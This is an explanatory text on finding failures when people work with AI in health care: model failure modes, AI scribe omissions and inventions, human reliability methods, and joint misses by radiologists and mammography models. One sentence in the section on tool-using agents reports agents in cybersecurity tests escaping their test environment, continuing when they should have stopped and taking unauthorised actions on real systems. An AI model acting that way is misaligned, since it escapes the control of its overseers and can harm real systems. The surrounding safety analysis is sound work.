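Variability is easy to confuse with instability. A language model that picks its words partly at random is variable because it can answer the same question differently each time. A warning light that turns from red to green at exactly 50% is unstable because a tiny fluctuation around 50% makes it flicker, even though it always gives the same response to the same reading.

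The method also asks whether people will use the output as the designer intended. They may misuse it, abuse it or stop using it.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary airport where an AI model recommends changes to the runway schedule. An aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, and both the air traffic controller and the model work out where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller can accept the model's recommendation or follow their own plan. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy, complex workload missed a chance to land it earlier.

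The analysis lists three failures that can occur when the recommendation reaches the controller: the recommended sequence keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or the controller takes too long to understand it. It then traces the causes and effects of the second failure. The model may be working with data at the edge of its design conditions, or small changes in the input may keep altering the sequence. In an emergency, a controller who cannot understand the recommendation gains nothing from the model. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the model altogether, or may follow recommendations without understanding them. Possible remedies include training that gives controllers a realistic idea of when to trust the model, and a warning when the data approach the edge of the design conditions, though this can be hard to detect. The airport could also watch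 for controllers who accept recommendations in an unusual pattern.

The airport example is imaginary, so it can't show whether analysts who use the questions find more failures than analysts who don't. It does show a gap in the list, because a recommendation could do well on all six questions and still take too long to read. Larwood and colleagues had to add "not understandable in a timely manner" as a separate failure mode, and they describe their questions as a starting point. Asking whether the output could be absent, misplaced or late covers part of this gap.

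### A framework for patient summaries

A summary written by a language model can go wrong in any sentence, so reviewers need an agreed list of what to look for. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMECA to create such a list for hospital discharge summaries. Eight experts from several disciplines searched the literature and brainstormed, then settled on 14 failure modes grouped into categories. They also adapted the usual ratings for occurrence, severity and detectability into five-point scales.

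To test the framework, the researchers had an open language model, GPT-OSS 120B, write 36 summaries from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved between rounds, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. The reviewers also filled in an adapted version of a standard usability questionnaire and gave the framework an average score of 79.2 out of 100.

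These results suggest that different people can use the framework in much the same way, though perhaps only after some practice. They are a weak basis for ranking the most critical failures. By the 3/*n* rule, a failure that never appeared in 36 independent summaries could still affect about 8% of all summaries, and summaries of the same four patients are not independent. Good agreement between reviewers also cannot reveal a failure that they all missed. To find its own most critical failures, a hospital would have to apply the scales to summaries of many more patients.

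### Omissions and inventions in clinical notes

Much of the recent evidence on how often language models fail in health care comes from AI scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Researchers mainly count omissions and inventions ("hallucinations"), but some errors are neither. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded that the clinician had applied the splint.

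Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts that a scribe had written for them:

- 18% left out something that the physician would have included.
- 11.5% contained an invention.
- 9.3% misreported or misattributed something said during the visit, such as recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.
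- 5.3% contained an error of one kind or another that could have led to serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Inventions were less common than omissions but more often dangerous. Physicians gave one of the two highest severity ratings to 9 of the 41 inventions and to 7 of the 64 omissions.

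Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors by sentence instead of by note. They tested 18 versions of their own note-writing software on the same 25 mock consultations, and two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript. Of the sentences in the notes, 1.47% were inventions, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The doctors judged that 84 inventions and 286 omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Because a note has many sentences, these low percentages still meant about one serious invention for every five notes and two serious omissions for every three.

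The averages include some versions that worked badly. One version, which extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 25 serious inventions in its 25 notes. Another, with more detailed instructions on style and structure, produced only one. So the conditions in the analyst's list should include the prompt, the written instructions the model receives. A hospital that changes the prompt needs to measure the failures again.

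Measured error rates also depend on how carefully people check. The physicians in Davis found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts, whereas Biro and colleagues (2025) found errors in 31 of 44 drafts (70%) from two other scribes, with an average of 2.9 errors per draft. The products may differ in quality, but the Davis physicians may also have missed errors. They reviewed drafts of their own consultations, typically about four hours afterwards and without a transcript, and omissions are easy to overlook because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

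Some patterns recur across products. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial scribes and found that omissions were the main type of error, as in Davis's and Biro's studies. Asgari and colleagues found that serious inventions were most common in the treatment plan section of the note. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports the same for two older models, with omissions concentrated in the patient's history and the physical examination. This could help a doctor with little time to check a draft, who can look for inventions by reading the plan closely. Finding an omission still requires remembering what the patient said.

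Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by humans also contain at least one error and four omissions on average. But in a direct comparison on five standard cases, reported by HealthDay (2026), 11 AI scribes produced lower-quality notes than 18 human note takers did.

### Models that act through tools

A wrong note does no harm until somebody relies on it. Many models now also work as agents, which search databases, run programs, send messages and change records, and a wrong action can take effect before anyone sees it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, have extended FMEA to such systems. Their AI-FMEA table lists the typical causes of each failure mode, the signals that could reveal it and the controls that could prevent or limit it. Four of its 12 entries, in simplified wording, are:

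| Failure mode | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Unclear instructions, too many permissions, wrong target | Action outside the task, use of passwords, attempt to delete something | Minimum permissions, independent check, human confirmation, a way to undo the action |
| Tool failure | Time-outs, a changed interface | Sudden rise in tool errors, unusually long runs | Monitoring, automatic cut-offs |
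| Outdated or poisoned memory | Stored information that never expires, unresolved contradictions | Reuse of old information, repeated claims without support | Filters on what enters memory, expiry, deletion |
| Information lost between agents | Repeated summarising, loosely worded messages | Missing facts, poorer quality after each handover | Fixed formats, extracts from the source, fewer handovers |

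The scheme sorts failures into four levels: the technical component, the loop in which the agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the wider network and its governance. One incident can involve all four. In some cybersecurity tests, for example, agents broke out of the test environment, carried on when they should have stopped, and took unauthorized actions that affected real systems, while the people running the tests were not supervising them closely enough.

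When analysing an agent, the analyst has to examine the whole run as well as the final answer, because an agent can take an unauthorised action and still give a correct answer. An agent that stops to ask for help when it lacks information has acted correctly, even though the task is unfinished. A failure may also have no single faulty part. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an assistant retrieves an outdated maintenance procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

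The most important control is an independent program outside the model that checks each action against what the task allows and that the agent can't switch off. A second agent is a less dependable checker, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the agents' failure rates to estimate how often both fail. Doing so is the same mistake as treating a reader and a model as independent.

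The AI-FMEA table is based on engineering judgement and published incidents, and gives no frequencies. Pan and colleagues suggest estimating risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but they note that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average severity depends heavily on rare events that may never occur in a test. It seems safer to block actions that could cause such events than to wait for a reliable estimate of their risk.

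### Whether the list can be complete

Engineers can list the ways a valve fails because its designers know its parts. Listing a learned model's failures is harder, because nobody wrote the rules it follows and the range of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Larwood and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to eliminate cases where a tiny change in a modern AI system's input alters its output, and that nobody yet has a dependable way to validate the limits of the conditions a system is designed for. On this view, a table of model failures gives false comfort because it may omit the one that causes an accident.

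The usual reply is that an analyst can classify a model's outputs and their effects without knowing the causes. An earlier paper by Mercolli and colleagues, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), treats the model as a step that takes an input and produces an output. If a mammogram shows a cancer, the model either marks it or misses it. Each statement in a clinical note is either supported by the conversation or not, and each important fact is either in the note or missing. Such categories cover failures that nobody has foreseen. For instance, *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* listed three failure modes before testing a system that explains heart scans to patients, and one of them was invented clinical implications. One report then wrongly inferred that a patient had received pacemaker treatment,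 an error that fit this category without anyone needing to predict it.

This reply works well for a model with a narrow range of outputs. It is weaker for an agent that can use a hospital's email, records and ordering system, because the agent's actions can have far more kinds of effect. The practical way to reduce their number is to remove permissions. Classifying outputs also requires people who agree on what is correct. When two radiologists judged whether the plain-language reports in the stress test were faithful to the facts, their agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

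Causes still matter for choosing a barrier. "No mark on a visible cancer" could result from a server fault or from a very faint tumour. A human reader will probably find an obvious cancer that a server fault left unmarked, but may well miss a faint one for the same reason the model did.

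## Listing the ways the operator can fail

An analyst lists the operator's failures in much the same way as the model's, starting from what each step of the task requires. The practical difference is that nobody can run a radiologist on thousands of old images overnight to see what goes wrong. The analyst has to rely more on watching people work, on a standard list of human errors, and on research into the conditions that bring errors on. The procedure has six steps:

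1. Break the task down into goals and steps.
2. Watch people do the work, ask them about it, and correct the breakdown wherever practice differs from the written procedure.
3. Go through a list of error types at each step and keep the credible ones.
4. Write down what would follow from each error and whether anyone would have a chance to put it right.
5. Identify the conditions that make the error likely, such as workload, tiredness, a confusing screen or too little time.
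6. Measure how often the error happens, or estimate it if nobody has measured it.

### From a task to a list of errors

Analysts usually break a task down with hierarchical task analysis. They put the overall goal at the top, divide it into sub-goals and steps, and add a plan that sets out when people do each one. They stop dividing when more detail would not reveal anything useful.

Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, did this for a 54-bed emergency surgery unit in an English teaching hospital. The goal of managing patients at risk of getting worse after an operation had eight sub-goals, and the plan depended on a warning score that nurses read off an electronic system. A raised score meant alerting a senior nurse or junior doctor, and a serious one meant calling a senior doctor.

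The researchers then went through the steps using SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, which was developed in the nuclear industry in the 1980s. SHERPA has 24 error types in five classes. The table lists some of these types, with made-up examples from reading mammograms with a model.

| Class | Some of the errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Omitted, mistimed, too much or too little, right action on the wrong object | The reader enters a recall for the wrong woman |
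| Checking | Omitted, incomplete, too early or too late | The reader checks the marked areas but not the rest of the image |
| Information retrieval | Not obtained, incomplete, wrong, misinterpreted | The reader takes a blank screen to mean that the model found nothing |
| Communication | Not passed on, incomplete, wrong, unclear | The reader recalls a woman without noting which spot caused concern |
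| Selection | Omitted, wrong | The reader opens the previous images instead of the new ones |

A nurse, two doctors and an outside practitioner helped find credible failures at every step of the ward's task. A junior doctor might open the wrong patient's record, or fail to recognise internal bleeding in someone who looked young and healthy. A nurse might read the warning score and not realise how much it mattered, so the response can be wrong even when the output is correct. Some errors already had a barrier. For example, if a nurse gave a doctor the wrong patient's details, the two would probably notice when they discussed the record.

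The list also helps analysts find errors that a task breakdown tends to hide. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, describe the long-standing distinction between errors of omission, which are failures to take a required action, and errors of commission, which are wrong or unnecessary actions. Analysts can easily find omissions by going through the required steps in the breakdown and imagining each one missing. Errors of commission are harder to find because the breakdown doesn't include the unnecessary things people might do, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark.

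### Conditions that make errors likely

The same few conditions kept coming up on the ward: heavy workload, too few staff, inexperience, missing or awkward equipment, and unclear procedures. A junior doctor might fail to alert a senior doctor because the senior doctor was in the operating theatre.

Some conditions matter much more than others. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give the most by which each condition is likely to multiply the chance of an error:

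| Condition | Greatest multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | 17 |
| Time pressure | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Displays or procedures with inconsistent meanings | 3 |
| Working at 3 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 2 |
| Boredom | 1.4 |
| Each 24 hours without sleep | 1.2 |

If these figures are roughly right, a hospital that introduces a model should worry more about readers who have never used it than about those at the end of a long shift. But the evidence is thinner than it looks from the table. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources, but only 180 papers met their standards. They left 32 of the method's 38 original multipliers unchanged, in some cases only because they found nothing new to contradict them. Williams devised the method, so the review was not independent.

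### Putting a probability on an error

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for turning such lists into probabilities. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Bell and Holroyd (2009) identified 17 methods that could be useful in hazardous industries. Three of the best known are THERP, SPAR-H and HEART.

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, comes from a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst splits a task into small elements, such as selecting a control on a panel, and looks up an error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for local conditions and for the effect of one error on the next, and combines them in a tree of possible outcomes. The method is thorough but slow, and users may need a week or two of training.

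SPAR-H, also from the US nuclear industry, is quicker because it has only two starting error probabilities, 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for diagnosing a situation. The analyst adjusts them for eight conditions, including stress, training and the time available.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, works in any industry. The analyst picks the closest of nine generic tasks, each with a nominal error probability, and then decides which error-producing conditions apply and how strongly. A condition that applies only in part has a smaller effect:

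factor = (greatest multiplier − 1) × share that applies + 1.

In Bell and Holroyd's example, an operator has to return a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. The nominal error probability is 0.003, and three conditions make things worse:

| Condition | Greatest multiplier | Share that applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is inexperienced | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
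| The task needs the opposite of a familiar technique | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| The operator misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The estimate is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4 = 0.11, or about one error in nine attempts.

The calculation helps analysts choose what to fix. If a redesign let the operator keep the familiar technique, the factor of 6 would disappear and the estimate would fall to about 0.02. But the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. An analyst who thought only a fifth of the technique problem applied would use a factor of 2 instead of 6 and get 0.04.

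Multiplying can even produce impossible probabilities. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives the example of a complex task with a nominal error probability of 0.16. Full time pressure multiplies this by 11, which makes 1.76, and the analyst has to treat failure as certain. SPAR-H has a correction that keeps the answer below 1. If *p* is the nominal probability and *m* is the product of the multipliers, then

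corrected probability = *pm* / (*p*(*m* − 1) + 1).

With the same figures, this gives 0.68.

### How accurate the estimates are

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 1997 experiment by Barry Kirwan and colleagues, which Bell and Holroyd describe. Thirty practitioners each estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks without knowing the true values, which the researchers knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, another nuclear method. The estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, and no method did better than the others, but users of the same method were less consistent than they should have been.

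*The International HRA Empirical Study* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014) describes a harder test at a nuclear power plant simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often licensed crews would fail at particular actions, without seeing how the crews had performed.

In one scenario, the plant lost the water supply to its three steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The procedure told crews to start emergency cooling once the level in two generators fell below 12%. But two of the three gauges were faulty and would never show such a low level. A crew could detect the fault only by noticing that two of the levels had stopped falling for no apparent reason. Seven of the ten crews started the cooling too late. Two of the other three started it in time because they had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which was another reason to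 start. Only one crew worked out in time that the gauges were wrong. Each crew was one person short, which added to its workload, and crews practised this kind of emergency only every six years.

Many of the analysts' estimates for this action were too low, although most put the chance of failure above 10%. In another set of scenarios, estimates for a single action differed by up to a factor of 100, even with the highest and lowest excluded. No method consistently gave cautious estimates, so an analyst can't ensure caution by choosing a particular method.

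A follow-up study in the United States gave the same method to more than one team. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that estimates from teams using the same method were usually within about a factor of ten of each other. Much of the remaining difference came from analysts' decisions about how to apply the method. Many teams again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action, which all four crews failed to complete.

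These results do not necessarily contradict Kirwan's. Estimates can correlate well with the truth across 30 tasks of varying difficulty and still be wrong by a factor of ten for any one of them. The methods seem good enough for comparing conditions and finding the worst steps. They are least trustworthy when the operator has to realise that the information on the screen is misleading, as an operator must when the model has failed. A screening programme that can measure its readers' misses should use those figures instead of estimates.

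### Failures that need a model to happen

Some human failures can happen only when a person works with a model. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, warn that safety work on AI often concentrates on technical criteria such as overall performance. A list based on those criteria would miss these failures. The examples in the table use a hypothetical intensive-care pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein and adjusts the dose itself.

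| Failure | Example | Condition that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the output | The nurse takes the planned dose for the dose the pump is giving now | The screen shows both in the same way |
| Ignoring a correct alarm | The nurse silences an alarm about a real blockage | Most alarms need no action |
| Using the model outside its purpose | A doctor connects a child to a pump designed for adults | Nobody has told staff about the limits |
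| Disuse | The nurse sets every dose by hand after two bad adjustments | The pump gives no reasons for its changes |
| Losing track | The nurse does not know that the dose has doubled overnight | The pump works for hours without needing attention |
| Taking over too late | The patient's blood pressure has collapsed before the nurse understands the problem | The pump raises the alarm only when it has run out of options |

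Following a wrong output belongs on the list as well, but it needs its own analysis because the model's failure causes the operator's.

SHERPA can cover most of these failures if the task breakdown includes steps such as "check what the pump has done since the last visit". The written procedure may have no such step, because the designers expected the pump to run without supervision.

Frequent alarms can lead even a careful nurse to ignore them. IVTEAM's *Principles of infusion pump safety* summarises a 2025 study by West and colleagues of ordinary pumps at a large health care system. In six months the pumps recorded 112,875 events in which something seemed to block the flow into the pump, or 29 for every 100 infusions started. The investigation led to a national recall and the removal of malfunctioning pumps. A nurse who gets an alarm that often has good reason to treat it as routine. Sujan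 and colleagues describe the same effect among people on a surgical ward, where doctors could become less responsive if nurses raised too many unnecessary concerns. The line "nurse ignores alarm" should therefore record how many alarms a nurse receives in a shift and how many of them need action.

For late takeovers, the analyst can check whether the total time the operator needs to notice the problem, understand it and act is shorter than the time left before harm occurs. The seven late crews at Halden started the cooling between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators had run dry. The delay came from noticing and understanding the problem, since none of the three successful crews had any trouble starting the cooling. Two of the late crews suspected that the gauges were wrong but kept working to restore the water supply, and in one of these the shift supervisor disagreed with the operators.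 A clearer alarm would help a crew that has not noticed anything, but a crew that is already suspicious needs a rule for when to abandon its current plan.

All seven crews started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. Once the generators were dry, the faulty gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to recognise. New information like this may allow an operator to recover from an error, so an analyst should record what the operator will learn after each one.

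### Three methods on the same clinical task

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* studied autonomous infusion pumps in intensive care. It applied SHERPA, bow-tie diagrams and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to the same clinical scenarios. The project led Britain's professional body for ergonomics to publish a white paper on human factors in health care AI.

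FRAM starts from how work normally goes. The analyst maps the activities, or functions, that people, machines and organisations carry out, and how each depends on others for information, resources, timing or control. The analyst also asks how and why each function varies in practice, and how that affects connected functions. The York project's FRAM analysis treated variation in how staff give infusions as neither good nor bad in itself. Staff may have to adapt when demands conflict, for instance by using a site on the patient's body that shows early signs of infection.

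Mark Sujan, who worked on the York project, also led the surgical ward study, which shows how SHERPA and FRAM differ. For the task of measuring patients' vital signs at set times, SHERPA recorded the failure "nurse does not do this, or does it late", with workload, staffing and missing equipment as the conditions. FRAM showed that nurses sometimes delayed on purpose, because the patient was asleep or somebody else was sicker. It also showed that doctors who were worried about a patient asked for more frequent measurements and wanted to be called at a lower warning score than the protocol required, a precaution that an error list would leave out because it isn't a failure.

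SHERPA was better at finding errors in particular steps, such as choosing the wrong patient on a screen, and it tied each suggested improvement to a specific risk. FRAM led to broader proposals, such as shared workspaces and care plans that anticipate complications, which a project team may lack the authority to carry out. The comparison was not independent, because the same researcher applied both methods. The FRAM analysis also drew on 31 interviews as well as workshops, while the SHERPA analysis drew on four experts, so some of FRAM's extra insight may have come from the extra effort.

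The ward study is also relevant to situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Staff kept an eye on patients not assigned to them, so they would already know something about a patient if a colleague needed help.

Suppose an autonomous pump can no longer control a patient's blood pressure and hands the task back to the nurse. SHERPA would direct the analyst to the message on the screen, which might leave out the doses given in the past hour. A bow-tie diagram would show the same nurse on both sides, because the nurse should notice the problem before the pressure falls and has to treat it afterwards. One emergency in the next bed could remove both barriers. FRAM would show how the pump changes the nurse's ordinary work. A nurse who adjusts doses by hand looks at the patient each time, and loses those occasions when the pump makes the adjustments.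 The nurse then takes over knowing less about the patient, even if the pump's message is perfect and nobody has missed a step.

### Blame and useful adaptation

Many safety researchers dislike error lists. Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that human failure accounts for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but they argue that the label "human error" hides how systems work and fail. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* accepts that research on individual error has been useful but concludes that the field has to move on to the failure of whole systems. A list that records "nurse measures vital signs late" may lead a manager to discipline the nurse or enforce the timetable. Strict enforcement would wake sleeping patients and take nurses away from sicker ones, so the new barrier could make the ward less safe.

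SHERPA also requires the analyst to record the conditions behind each error. In the process industries, analysts are supposed to look first for ways to rely less on people, and only then for ways to make the job easier. Sujan and colleagues note that flexible adaptation can sometimes contribute to a patient's decline. Without a list, an analyst could easily overlook a step where one slip could kill somebody.

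That is a good defence of the method, but the ward study shows how easily practice falls short of it. Its participants identified staffing and equipment problems, but many of their suggestions were for training, teamwork and better procedures. One remedy is to add a worksheet column for why a competent person might deliberately do what each entry describes. For example, readers may open the model's marks before looking at the images themselves because they have a backlog to clear. In that case, locking the marks until they have finished a first look would slow them down further, so the unit would also need to give them more time.

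## When the person and the model miss different things

When a reader and a model check each other, the joint-miss rate (the share of cancers that both miss) matters more than either one's own miss rate, because a woman can still be recalled if only one of them misses her cancer.

To measure it, an analyst needs cases with a known outcome, and an answer from each party that the other has not seen. Every cancer then falls into one of four cells:

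| | Model finds it | Model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader finds it** | Both find it | Only the reader finds it |
| **Reader misses it** | Only the model finds it | Joint miss |

The failures are complementary if the reader or the model usually finds the cancers the other misses, and shared if both usually miss the same ones. The count of misses should include cases the model cannot process, because nothing checks the reader on those.

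### Why hard cases cause joint misses

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied an early program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. They give this formula for the joint-miss rate, here in words:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance.

The two miss rates are averages over all cancers. The covariance measures whether the cancers that are hard for the model are also hard for the reader. If it is zero, multiplying the two rates gives the rate at which both miss the same cancer. If it is positive, there are more joint misses than multiplication predicts, and if it is negative, there are fewer.

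In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers, half are clear and half are faint. The reader misses 20. Models A and B each miss 30, but A's misses are mostly faint cancers and B's are mostly clear ones.

| | 50 clear cancers | 50 faint cancers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's miss rate | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Model A's miss rate | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Model B's miss rate | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Expected joint misses, reader and A | 0.25 | 8.75 | 9 |
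| Expected joint misses, reader and B | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 |

Multiplying the average miss rates predicts 6 joint misses with either model, but there are 9 with A and 3 with B. The extra 3 with A occur only because the person and the model both miss faint cancers more often. Neither sees the other's answer, and their misses are independent within each group. The covariance of their miss rates is 0.03 for A and −0.03 for B, so three times as many cancers get past the pair with A as with B, even though the two models have the same test score.

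In breast screening, real models seem to resemble A. If a model's misses were unrelated to the radiologists', it would find about the same share of the cancers they caught as of the cancers they missed. RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* describes a test on three-dimensional mammograms in which a model correctly located 84.4% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but only about a third of the interval cancers, those discovered after a normal screening result. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a British study of 306,839 cases, reports that a model flagged 41.2% of interval cancers, which is useful but leaves most of them unflagged.

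Strigini and colleagues distinguish random lapses, which a second look of any kind may catch, from systematic misses, which only somebody or something with different weaknesses will catch. A model that is especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could therefore be valuable even if it is much worse at detecting the rest.

In their invented example, a designer can prevent more missed cancers by improving the model on difficult cancers than on easy ones, even though only 10% of the cancers are difficult. A reader working with the model's marks misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the model's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, because the reader finds most easy cancers with or without a mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

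The miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the original pair would miss 23.5%, so a screening unit can't simply adopt a figure from a trial that used harder cases than its own.

The formula applies when the reader and the model work separately. If the reader sees the marks first, the marks may also sway the reader's judgement and add to the dependence.

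### The Seoul count

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fills in all four cells for 454 women at a hospital in Seoul. Each woman had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. The researchers ran a commercial model on the mammograms and compared its results with what the hospital's radiologists had reported at the time.

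| | Model found it | Model missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologists found it** | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| **Radiologists missed it** | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| **Total** | 271 | 183 | 454 |

The radiologists missed 46.5% of the cancers and the model missed 40.3%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 85 of the same cancers (0.465 × 0.403 × 454), but both missed 145. The covariance between their misses is about 0.13. The radiologists missed 24% of the cancers that the model found and 79% of those that it missed, as the columns of the table show.

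If the hospital had acted on everything that either the person or the model found, detection on mammograms would have risen from 53.5% to 68.1%, with the model adding 66 detected cancers. If their misses had been independent, multiplying their miss rates would have given a detection rate of about 81%, roughly twice the gain.

Part of the shortfall may be due to images that showed no sign of cancer, rather than to how well anybody read them. The 211 cancers that radiologists missed on mammograms were found by other means, such as ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or a physical examination. When a cancer did not show on a mammogram, the researchers used the woman's latest mammogram from the previous 12 months, which may not have shown it either.

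Invisible cancers alone could account for the whole excess of joint misses, although the study does not show how many there were. Suppose that 133 of the 145 joint misses were invisible. Of the remaining 321 cancers, the model would have missed 50 and the radiologists 78. If those misses were independent, the model and the radiologists would both miss about 12 of the same cancers (50 × 78/321), which is how many joint misses remain.

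The right barrier depends on why the cancer was missed. A better model or a more careful reader might catch a faint cancer that the person and the model both overlooked, but when the cancer doesn't appear in the image, the barrier has to be another kind of test, such as ultrasound or MRI.

The comparison was also uneven. The radiologists could use earlier mammograms and worked alongside ultrasound examinations, while the model had only the current mammogram. Its makers designed it for ordinary screening of both breasts, but women who had had a mastectomy had images of only one. About 80% of the women had dense breast tissue, which makes cancers harder to see, and nearly all were Asian. Jung and colleagues cite two other studies, in which the share of cancers missed by both the model and the radiologists was 8% and 22.1%, compared with 31.9% in theirs. The Seoul count is good evidence that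 dependence can be large, but not good evidence of how often both miss a cancer in ordinary screening.

### Counts from screening programmes

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, two radiologists and a model separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with the model's marks in view and decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report that this led to 269 cancer diagnoses. At least one radiologist had flagged 250 of these cancers, and the model had flagged 246, including 19 that neither radiologist had flagged.

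A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), used a similar arrangement with a different model and found 115 cancers among 15,356 women. The model flagged 10 of these cancers that the radiologists had not, and missed 13 that the radiologists had flagged.

Neither study can fill in the joint-miss cell, because women without a flag had no further tests. For Stockholm, an estimate from the other three cells, assuming independence, gives about two joint misses. That is implausibly few, since interval cancers are a regular part of screening. Dembrower and colleagues planned a later follow-up to look for them. Until such a follow-up is complete, a study of this kind can show how many extra cancers a model finds, but not how many the readers and the model both miss.

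Two other studies did follow the women. *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* (Yee) reports on a Korean trial with 148 cancers after one year. The model missed 15, and radiologists found 12 of those, so both missed three. A larger Dutch study looked back at 42,236 mammograms and included cancers found after the screening visit, either between screenings or later. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports that one radiologist caught 46.9% of the cancers, the model caught 48.6%, and at least one of them caught 60.2%. *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto) gives the total as 580 cancers, which is enough to work out the four cells.

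| Study | Human readers | Both found | Model only | Humans only | Joint misses | Joint misses if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul (Jung and colleagues) | Hospital radiologists | 205 | 66 | 38 | 145 | 85 |
| Netherlands (Hall) | One radiologist | 205 | 77 | 67 | 231 | 158 |
| Korea (Yee) | Radiologists | 128 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Stockholm (Dembrower and colleagues) | Two radiologists | 227 | 19 | 23 | Unknown | Unknown |
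| Germany (Lehnen and colleagues) | Two radiologists | 92 | 10 | 13 | Unknown | Unknown |

The Dutch figures look very similar to those from Seoul, although the women, the model and the type of screening were different. The radiologist missed 27% of the cancers the model found and 78% of those it missed. The same caution applies, because some cancers found later may have been too small to see at the time, or not there at all. The Korean trial has too few cases that both the radiologist and the model missed to measure how dependent their misses are.

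If only cancers found through screening are counted, humans and models each appear to miss very few. When cancers that emerged later during follow-up are included, the table shows that those missed by both the human and the model make up about 40% of the Dutch total.

### Which cancers each side misses

An analyst who knows what kinds of cancer a model and human readers each miss can decide where a second check would be most useful. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked for patterns in 26 cancers on which a model and human readers had disagreed. The model had missed 15 and the human readers 11. Fourteen radiologists then described each cancer without knowing whether the model or the human readers had missed it.

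The cancers that the model missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. The radiologists also reported "no visible lesion" in 29% of their assessments of the model's misses, compared with 16% for people's misses. The researchers suggest that people had more often overlooked a cancer, while the model had more often scored it below the cut-off.

The sample is too small and too selected to support a general rule:

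- The 26 cancers came from a pool of 1,829 examinations that contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does.
- Ten of the 11 human misses came from a single centre, in Padua, and the researchers could not explain why.
- A cancer counted as a human miss if at least one reader had passed it as normal, even if other readers had caught it.
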